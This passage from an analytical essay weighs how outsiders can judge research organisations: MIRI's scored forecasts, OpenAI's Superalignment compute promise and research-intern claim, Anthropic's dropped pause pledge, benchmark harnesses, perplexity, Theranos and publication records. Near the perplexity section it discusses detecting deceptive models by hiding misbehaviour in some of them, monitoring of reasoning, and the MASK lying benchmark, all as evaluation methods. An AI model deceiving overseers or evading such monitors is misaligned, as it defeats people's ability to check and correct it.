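A year later, when MIRI (2016) answered questions from the public, Soares counted logical induction as serious progress on two of the five problems, and maybe three. His colleague Scott Garrabrant had developed the method, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

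The method treats probabilities as prices. If a ticket pays $1 when some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7, and nobody has calculated that digit, a sensible price is about ten cents. Traders buy and sell tickets on many such statements while a slower process works through proofs and settles some of the statements. Garrabrant and his co-authors defined good prices as those that don't let any trader running an efficient program make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They then described an algorithm and proved that its prices meet this definition. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it showed that the definition is achievable.

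An outsider with the right training can check that proof, but whether it amounts to serious progress is a matter of opinion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported in the same discussion that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the work important and theoretically interesting. Open Philanthropy's reviewers, however, had found the preliminary results unimpressive, and its technical advisers doubted that this kind of problem would matter for safety. The result is therefore decent evidence of MIRI's competence, but little evidence about whether it was working on the right problems. Soares's target also allowed for success on any of five problems, which is easier than succeeding on one named beforehand.

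### MIRI's numerical forecasts

MIRI also made more precise forecasts, which few research organisations do. For each year from 2015 to 2018, its research leaders predicted how much progress they would make in each area, and afterwards they scored the results. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the scale, on which 1 means "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". Each cell in the table below shows the forecast followed by the score.

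| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world that contains it) | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Robust delegation (how to build capable agents that people can trust with a task) | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to stop parts of a system working at cross purposes) | – | – | – | 2, 2 |
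| Other | – | – | – | 2, 2 |

MIRI's forecasts up to 2017 look rather good, partly because it rearranged its research areas in 2018. Robust delegation combines most of three older areas. In 2016 MIRI had expected little progress in one of them and a modest amount in the other two, but it made more than expected in the first and less in the others. These errors largely cancel out when the areas are combined. The average forecast for 2016 was off by 1.2 points across the original five areas, but by only a third of a point across the merged ones. MIRI pointed out this problem itself.

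In 2018 no area beat its forecast and three fell short. Garrabrant made the forecasts and did the scoring, although he led the research on agent foundations and had written some of the work being scored. He does not seem to have been generous. One of the better results on embedded world-models appeared in 2018, and he thought it deserved a 2. But his colleagues had produced it in 2017, so he counted it towards that year and gave 2018 a 1.

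Low marks from a researcher assessing his own programme are fairly good evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence of how much the programme achieved, because nobody outside MIRI scored it and one person's idea of "modest" can change from year to year. The scale also started at "limited", so it had no mark for a year in which researchers made no progress or found that an approach didn't work.

In its review of 2018, MIRI explained that more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, under its new policy of nondisclosure by default. His forecasts and scores covered only work that MIRI expected to make public, so he had to predict both how much his colleagues would discover and how much of it they would publish. MIRI decided that the share published was too hard to predict and registered no forecasts for 2019.

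The reason is understandable, but donors had very little evidence to judge by. MIRI warned them that the 2018 scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It described progress in its new, private research directions as "steady and significant", though significantly slower than it would have liked. Donors could not check this, and in 2020 MIRI itself concluded that the research had largely failed.

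MIRI still had one target that anyone could check, which was to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. By the time of the review, it thought six to eight was more likely. The target measured hiring rather than research results.

MIRI could have kept its research secret and still made forecasts. Each year it could have written private forecasts and scores, left them with a trusted outsider, and agreed to release them after five years or if it abandoned the research. LIGO's sealed envelope worked similarly. Donors would still have had to wait, but MIRI would have known that they would eventually see whether its private optimism had been justified.

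### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made a much larger promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), setting itself the goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead a new team, and OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

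According to a footnote, solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convinced "the machine learning and safety community". This was better than letting OpenAI judge its own success. But that community has no agreed way of reaching a verdict, and it includes people who disagree about nearly everything relevant, so OpenAI could probably have found some experts who were convinced and some who were not.

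The team lasted ten months and published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous, but their accounts were consistent with Leike's, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew,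 summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI could have argued that it had not broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, the team had no grounds to complain when OpenAI disbanded it. The announcement had also dedicated the computing power to the problem, and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted the computing power they used too.

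It is also unclear what the 1% to 2% is a percentage of. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its supply had doubled by the following May, the promised amount would have been only 10% of the new total. Comparing 1% to 2% of the total with the original 20% might therefore exaggerate the shortfall. But growth could explain the whole shortfall only if OpenAI's supply had increased at least tenfold in those ten months.

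Failing to supply a promised input can be much stronger evidence about an organisation's seriousness than supplying it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of organisations that are serious about a promise like this supply the computing power, and that 50% of the rest supply it anyway. If the computing power arrives, the odds that the organisation is serious rise by a factor of 1.8 (90/50). If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of five (50/10). The public found out that OpenAI hadn't supplied it only after the team had gone, but could have learned this within months if OpenAI had defined the 20% and published the team's allocation every quarter.

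The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not formally missed its main target. But in September 2026 it wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, meaning AI systems developing their own successors without human researchers. That makes it hard to believe the company expects to convince anyone by July 2027 that it has solved the core problems.

### The automated research intern

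OpenAI has since set dates for a related goal, an AI system that can do AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met the first target, based on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed a three-day task only once would arguably satisfy it.

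OpenAI published a good deal of evidence. By mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI also calculated that its research organisation got 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. eWeek notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It also includes any time agents spend on experiments nobody needed.

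Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that they generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even if agents succeeded at 80% of these tasks, they would have finished fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so people presumably intervene more often in tasks lasting days, which are the ones in its definition.

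None of this contradicts the claim, since human interns also need help and the definition allows for human direction. A single intervention could be anything from answering a quick question to rescuing a failed project.

The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 10 clearly fail and 50 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Anyone checking the claim would want to know how many tasks OpenAI excluded and whether human experts agree with the classifier on a random sample of the rest.

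OpenAI had an incentive to announce success on time, and it chose the definition, the data and the marker. It also published facts it could have withheld, such as the rate of human intervention and how little agents contribute to high-level planning. A reasonable outsider should probably accept that agents now do a great deal of OpenAI's routine research work. The announcement that it had met the target in the promised month adds little to that, because OpenAI could probably have said the same a few months earlier or later.

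The March 2028 target will be harder to interpret. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated researcher that works under human supervision and advances both deep learning and alignment. The 2023 plan centred on a similar system, but its deadline was for solving alignment, whereas the 2028 deadline is for building the researcher. Meeting the new deadline would be evidence of OpenAI's competence, but it could also be bad news if alignment had not kept pace.

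Missing the target would also be ambiguous, because OpenAI might have fallen behind or held back for good reasons. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was calling for the industry to slow down the same weekend the company published its figures. If OpenAI wants credit for restraint in 2028, it would help to state now which safety results it requires before going ahead. Outsiders could then tell a decision to wait from an ordinary delay.

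### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A promise to stop under certain conditions is harder to assess than a research target, because nobody can tell whether the organisation will keep it until those conditions arise. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards, with Anthropic itself judging whether that had happened.

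Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

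Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told the magazine that he understood the change but worried about losing fixed thresholds. A threshold forces a decision when a model crosses it. Without one, danger could build up gradually and never trigger an alarm. Critics can add that Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023. A developer that promises to pause should expect competitors to carry on, since that is what makes the promise a sacrifice.

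A pause by one company may well achieve little, and a company that has come to believe this is more honest if it changes its policy openly than if it keeps a pledge it doesn't intend to honour. But recruits, customers and legislators may have trusted Anthropic partly because of the pledge, and they can't take back the trust they have already given. The new condition also deserves little weight, because outsiders can't see how far ahead a laboratory is, and the leading laboratories are usually close enough for each to say that it has no significant lead.

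Anthropic had to give up little to keep the pledge while it judged its safeguards adequate. During that time, a company that meant to keep it would have behaved the same as one that did not, so Anthropic's behaviour was little evidence of its intent (the likelihood ratio was close to 1). Most of the evidence came when keeping the pledge began to look burdensome.

OpenAI's charter contained a promise with the same weakness. If another developer was close to building safe human-level AI first, the company would stop competing with it and help it. Tech Brew, again drawing on the New Yorker, says that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, made this clause his top safety demand during negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, according to the report, he found that Microsoft could veto any merger under the clause. Members of the public could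 not have learned of this veto from reading the charter.

Public appeals for restraint may bind a company even less. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in such filings, so the filing is probably a better guide than the appeal to what Anthropic considers itself obliged to do.

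Even a real pause can be narrower than it sounds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to. But Anthropic's post at the end of that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described pausing some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Whether Anthropic had paused therefore depends on how much training has to stop to count as a pause.

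On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction may have done what OpenAI intended, which was to move a risky model into a more secure environment, but it would have disappointed anyone hoping to slow AI research in general. A useful pledge to pause therefore has to specify which models and activities will stop, and what will happen to the computing power this frees.

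### Two scores on one test

An outside marker helps only if everyone agrees in advance on how to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026.

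The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and helps determine what information the model has at each step. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. It got the higher score with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what information remains available to the model during a long task.

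Both scores are legitimate, but the standard harness is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the other harness may give a better idea of what Astra can do for customers who use OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

If OpenAI had promised a score of at least 90% by September, it would have met the target on one version and missed it on the other. The public can see this only because an independent organisation ran both versions and published the results together. A company assessing its own work would have had a strong incentive to choose the higher score, and might not have mentioned the lower one. Even a test with fixed environments and numerical scores left this room for choice, and a target worded as "research intern" or "adequate safeguards" leaves much more.

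### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a measure that all the major laboratories could report. OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual way to report the result is as log-perplexity:

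log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the recent model.

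Pachocki wants to use perplexity and other measurements to define the first of OpenAI's proposed capability limits, and to require a concrete monitoring milestone before going beyond it. He expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure of capability. It is a single number that researchers have tracked for years, and it keeps changing after models reach full marks on ordinary tests. Microsoft has shown that a company other than OpenAI can report it. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and got 0.819. The two companies divide text into tokens in the same way, so the scores are directly comparable.

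Other developers would find this harder because the main evaluation data is OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't inspect, and because different ways of dividing text into tokens give different scores. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method may partly explain the shape of its graph.

A larger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from later stages, especially from teaching models to reason step by step. Pachocki acknowledges that this teaching does not reduce perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

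Goodhart's law would make this worse. Once regulators used perplexity to decide who could continue, developers would have a reason to put their effort into the later stages of training, or to choose evaluation data that made their models look less advanced. The link between perplexity and capability could then weaken.

The lowest achievable score is also unknown. It is above zero, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining avoidable error if that score is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

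Even a perfect measure of capability would not show whether OpenAI is on track to build a safe superintelligence. An honest model and a deceptive one could have the same perplexity, so the score provides almost no evidence about alignment. Its proper use is to determine when developers need to prove that their safeguards work, but the proposal is much vaguer about what would count as proof. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written-out reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

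In 2023, OpenAI had the beginnings of a better safety milestone. Its Superalignment team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods could detect them. Outsiders could turn this into something like LIGO's test with fake signals by hiding various kinds of misbehaviour in some models but not others and asking a developer to identify the bad ones. The developer would have to commit in advance to a detection rate, a limit on false alarms and a date. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models from the inside. These organisations would be well placed to run such a test. Failing it would be a good reason not to build a superintelligence yet, although passing would not prove that the same methods could detect deception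 in one.

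## What does a publication record show?

Many research organisations set no targets that outsiders can check, but most publish papers. A good paper describes what a group did in enough detail for other specialists to judge the work and perhaps repeat it. Writing one takes skill, so a good paper is evidence of competence. It is also some evidence of honesty, because it gives critics something specific to attack.

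In 2018, physicists at Delft University of Technology, working with Microsoft, published a paper in the journal *Nature* reporting strong evidence of Majorana particles, which Microsoft hoped to use to build a quantum computer. Two other physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, thought the graphs looked odd and asked for the underlying data. They found that the team had left out measurements that didn't fit its conclusion, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. The paper gave Frolov and Mourik graphs to question, which an announcement from Microsoft alone would not have done.

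Papers are much weaker evidence about whether the research is heading towards the organisation's goal, as MIRI's work on logical induction showed. Even if the Delft result had been right, a useful computer based on it could still have been decades away or impossible.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company led by Elizabeth Holmes, is a well-known case of a missing publication record. It claimed that it could run hundreds of common blood tests on a tiny drop of blood, and investors valued it at $9 billion.

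John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, questioned Theranos in *Stealth research* (2015). The company had appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*, *Forbes* and *Fortune*, but hardly at all in peer-reviewed journals. On 5 January 2015 he searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found only two that Theranos employees had helped to write, both on unrelated subjects.

*JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science* (Wilson, 2015) quotes Ioannidis's complaint that such secrecy "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". He did not accuse Theranos of fraud, and he could not have known about any from a PubMed search. He also doubted that healthy people would benefit from frequent blood tests, since more testing produces more false alarms and more unnecessary treatment. That objection would have applied even if the technology had worked perfectly.

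According to The Stanford Daily, Theranos's lawyers urged Ioannidis to recant or soften his criticism, arguing that the company was obtaining approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He refused. Several months later Eleftherios Diamandis, head of clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, compared the company's claims about speed, cost, pain and delivery of results with what ordinary laboratories already offered. He concluded that Theranos was not breaking new ground, as BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos’ Research* recounts.

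In October 2015, eight months after Ioannidis's article, John Carreyrou reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Theranos was using its own machine for only a small fraction of its tests. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

The lack of papers was a particularly bad sign because Theranos could easily have produced a convincing one without revealing how its machine worked. It only had to take blood from the same people in the usual way and in its own way, and compare the results. Brian Kidd and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York ran a similar comparison without the company's help. Over five days in July 2015, they sent 60 healthy adults to Theranos and to two conventional laboratories for the same common tests. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other laboratories.

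Suppose that 80% of companies with a working blood test would publish a comparison like this before selling the test widely, and that only 20% of companies without one would manage to. The likelihood ratio for publishing nothing is then 20 divided by 80, or one quarter, so someone who initially gave the test an even chance of working should have lowered that estimate to 20%. The drop would be much smaller for a company whose only possible paper would take ten years to write or would give away its main invention.

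### Successful companies that published little

People remember Theranos because it collapsed, but how much its lack of published papers should have worried anyone depends partly on how many sound companies also publish almost nothing.

In 2019 Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and Ioannidis published a count of papers from 47 healthcare "unicorns", start-ups that had been valued at $1 billion or more. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had "exited", usually by being bought or by selling shares to the public. The researchers took valuations up to November 2017 from the data company CB Insights, searched PubMed for each company's papers, and used another database to count citations. They defined a highly cited paper as one with at least 50 citations. Ioannidis told MedCity News, for *What's behind sky-high valuations of biopharma startups* (2019), that this threshold was arbitrary, though few papers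 reach it.

| | Still private | Exited |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 (8%) | 47 (11%) |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 (56%) | 12 (41%) |

According to MedTech Dive, 23andMe, which sells genetic tests, had 107 papers and Adaptive Biotechnologies had 89, together 46% of the private companies' total. The other 16 private companies averaged about 14 papers each, the same as the exited companies. Oscar Health, Outcome Health and GuaHao had none.

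Muoio reports in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that the researchers found no significant correlation between a company's valuation and its publications. They studied only 47 companies, so they could easily have missed a weak relationship. Still, a billion-dollar valuation clearly does not mean that investors have seen a strong published record, and they may not have seen anything better in private. Ioannidis told MedCity News (*Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*, 2019) that even investors with medical degrees or doctorates may not understand the science, because biomedicine is so specialised. As a journal editor, he usually relies on other specialists himself.

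The count does not establish that companies without papers are more likely to fail. If exiting counts as success, 41% of the successes had no highly cited paper, against 56% of the rest. Having no highly cited paper therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, which would lower a 10% chance of success to about 8%. This small difference could easily be due to chance. An exit is also a poor measure of whether the science worked. The drug company AbbVie agreed to pay up to about $10 billion for Stemcentrx, which had 16 papers, one of them highly cited, but later abandoned Stemcentrx's main drug.

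Acerta Pharma also had only one highly cited paper when AstraZeneca bought it for more than $7 billion. The Stanford Daily reports that someone at Acerta had fabricated laboratory data on its leading leukaemia drug. But the drug worked in clinical trials, and AstraZeneca now earns billions of dollars a year from it. The fabrication, however serious, did not mean that the company was going in the wrong direction.

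Moderna is an even better example for defenders of secretive companies. It raised $2 billion in venture capital between 2011 and 2017. In 2020, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported, vaccine experts were still worried that it relied on press releases rather than journal papers. They were right to withhold judgement, but Moderna then tested its Covid-19 vaccine on about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo, and the vaccine prevented about 94% of symptomatic cases.

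Some investors thought Ioannidis and his colleagues had overstated the importance of papers. Racquel Bracken of the venture firm Venrock objected that the sample consisted largely of technology companies and had little to do with biology. Cahan replied that fewer than a third were digital health companies. Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners said papers were only a small part of the scrutiny companies faced, and that having to publish more would burden them. Ioannidis largely agreed that start-ups should not become "publication factories". He wanted perhaps one well-documented paper to support a company's extraordinary claim.

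An outsider can learn more by asking whether a company has tested the claim on which everything else depends than by counting its papers. *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (Day, Shah and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring this. It gave each of 224 American companies one point for every registered clinical trial and one for every filing with the FDA. It used these instead of papers because papers can appear late and may have little to do with patients' health.

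Of the 224 companies, 98 scored zero and 45 scored five or more. Among those that scored zero, 32 still made numerical claims on their websites about improving patients' health. Companies earned a point for a trial whether or not the product worked, so the score measured a company's willingness to be tested more than its success.

Day and colleagues report an r² of 0.08 between this score and how much money a company had raised, which implies a correlation of about 0.28, although they describe this as no correlation. In a sample of 224 companies, chance would rarely produce one that large. Investors may have given a little weight to clinical evidence, or companies with more money may have been able to afford more trials. *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention* describes two companies that had each produced two relevant publications, though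 one had €29.3 million in funding and the other had €0.1 million.

An AI laboratory's claims are rarely as easy to test as the accuracy of a blood test. When an organisation such as SSI publishes no research, what we can infer about its credibility depends on what it could have published without harming its plans.

### Recognition that comes late

A group may also publish excellent work that others ignore for years. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA so that it provoked much less inflammation. *Nature* had rejected the paper, and it attracted little attention when another journal published it. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccines use modified RNA of this kind, and the two scientists won a Nobel Prize in 2023. A funder counting the paper's citations in 2007 would have learned very little about its importance.

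In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) investigated whether this is a general pattern. They tracked the citations of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, in every discipline, for 14 years.

The researchers measured novelty by looking at which journals each article cited. An article that cites a journal of fluid mechanics alongside one on bird behaviour may be combining ideas that nobody has combined before. They identified pairs of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave a new pair more weight if other articles rarely cited its two journals alongside the same third journals. Only 11% of articles contained any new pair. They called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

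They then compared highly novel articles with articles that had no new pairs, allowing for differences such as field, number of authors and number of references. After 14 years, highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field. They were less likely to be in that group for the first three years, however, and became more likely only from the fourth. Moderately novel articles, which had new pairs but were not in the top 1% for novelty, took at least nine years to gain a significant advantage.

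Highly novel articles also appeared in less prestigious journals, with an impact factor (roughly, the average number of recent citations per article) 18% lower. Those that became highly cited did so because researchers in other fields cited them. An evaluator who looks only at the last two or three years, or asks only specialists in the group's own field, is therefore likely to undervalue the most original work.

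Unusual combinations of journals are only a rough measure of originality. A mathematician could have a revolutionary idea while citing the same three journals as everyone else, and an article with a strange list of references may just be muddled. A journal had also accepted every article in the sample, so the results can't be used to excuse an organisation that has published nothing.

Novel work often starts out obscure, but this is a weak excuse for an organisation with an obscure record, because most obscure work isn't novel. Suppose that 1% of papers are highly novel, and that in their first three years these are half as likely as the average paper to reach the most cited 1%. Learning that a young paper has not reached that group then raises the chance that it is highly novel from 1% to about 1.005%. Even after 14 years, when highly novel papers have 40% higher odds than usual of being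 among the most cited 1%, only about 1.4% of them are.

A lack of citations should count only slightly against a young organisation. The fair way to judge recent work is to read it, or to pay someone with the expertise to read it. It is more worrying if other researchers still ignore an organisation's work after it has existed for ten years.

### Safety results that come with a better model

AI safety papers often report that a new model or method scores higher on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Even if the score is accurate, the improvement may have little to do with safety research, because a model that is better at nearly everything may also do better on the safety test.

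In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how common this was. They collected dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one general capability score for each model, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability.

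Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and with the computing power used in training. For example, TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation with capability of about 0.8. Scores on tests of social bias were much less closely correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. The researchers used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

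If every developer's models improve on these benchmarks as they grow, the improvement is not evidence that one developer is on track to solve alignment, and it does not help a funder decide whether a laboratory's safety team is achieving anything. It can still be a good reason to use a model, because mistakes are often dangerous and a more capable model may therefore be safer. For example, a medical assistant that gives fewer wrong doses is better, whatever the reason for the improvement.

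These models are now old, and the correlations might differ among current ones, but the method is still useful because anyone with enough models can recalculate the correlations. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and another group of colleagues, shows how to design a test that avoids the problem. It first asks a model factual questions in a neutral way to find out what it believes, then puts it in a situation where it has a reason to lie. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answer, so a model can be honest but wrong. Among 30 models, the larger ones were generally more accurate but no more honest.

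An outsider reading a laboratory's safety result can ask what an equally capable model would have scored without the new method. A paper that includes this comparison is far more informative than one that only compares this year's model with last year's. A count of the laboratory's safety papers doesn't show this difference, and it depends on what the laboratory chooses to call safety research.

### How much research $10 million should buy

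Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, was the subject of a dispute about how much a young organisation should achieve with its funding. In 2023 a small group of anonymous critics, including a safety researcher with more than four years' experience, judged that its research fell short. They wrote that the research was highly exploratory and had limited experimental evidence, and that its hypotheses were often too unclear for others to criticise.

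Some readers thought this unfair. They said Conjecture was deliberately taking long shots, most of which would fail, and that such research usually takes a while to produce results.

The critics replied that $10 million is more than enough to try several approaches. The organisations they were evaluating received more than that each year. At a generous $300,000 per employee, $10 million pays for about 33 years of one person's work, and a typical start-up gets only $0.5 million to $1.5 million in its first funding round. If $10 million produced no success, the critics would conclude that the organisation had either grown too fast around an unproven idea or tried several ideas that had all failed.

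A group could also earn their respect with a failed project if it investigated the idea thoroughly enough to show that it didn't work, since this would save others from trying it. They admitted that their standard would sometimes reject a group that would have succeeded with more time, but they thought the money and people could do more good elsewhere.

Conjecture called the critique a hit piece. It said the critique contained inaccuracies, criticised strategies Conjecture had already dropped, and obscured the details of private conversations so much that Conjecture could not respond properly. The last complaint has some merit, because readers can't check what an anonymous critic heard from an anonymous source. But the critics' anonymity doesn't weaken their arguments about published research, because anyone can read the research.

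The figure of 33 person-years is less decisive than it looks, partly because it leaves no money for computing power, which can be a large expense in AI research. If computing took a third of the budget, 22 person-years would remain. More importantly, 33 people working for one year can't necessarily do what three people could do in 11. Some ideas occur to people only after they understand why an earlier one failed, and a larger staff may do little to speed this up.

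People also find it hard to agree on which long shots have succeeded. The critics praised work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its training might reward it for saying something else. They thought the work had clarified a confusing concept. One commenter replied that it had left most readers more confused, and another that good conceptual work often has that effect.

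The critics were still right to expect a visible record from expensive, risky research. The evidence on novel papers suggests that outsiders should be patient when recognition is slow, but it doesn't excuse unclear hypotheses or unreported failures. A group can explain within a year what it tried, what it expected and what happened, even if nobody appreciates the work for another ten years. Donors to a group that has spent $10 million can reasonably ask for that much, unless publishing it would be dangerous.

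### When papers become cheap

Until recently, it was hard to produce many competent papers without competent people, but AI systems are removing this constraint. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed.

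On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

If each manuscript took a specialist two weeks to check, checking 722 would take about 30 years of full-time work. The Lean proofs make this much easier because nobody has to search them for a faulty step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the manuscript, and decide whether the result is interesting. The release is strong evidence that OpenAI has a capable model, but the number of manuscripts adds little to that evidence, since a company that can generate 100 sound papers can probably generate 700.

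Empirical research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. A program can confirm that an experiment ran and that the averages are correct, but deciding whether the experiment answered the question takes judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

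Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. The authors might also have favoured their own approach. But if the pattern holds for now, the number of papers that look like research will grow faster than the amount of good research. Outsiders will find the two harder to tell apart, because working code and careful formatting are no longer signs that a skilled person spent months on a problem.

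Suppose that 80% of strong groups and 20% of weak ones could once produce ten respectable papers in a year. Strong groups were then four times as likely as weak ones to do so. If AI raises these figures to 95% and 90%, strong groups are only about 1.06 times as likely, and a funder can learn almost nothing from the ten papers about which kind of group wrote them.

### Signs that are harder to produce

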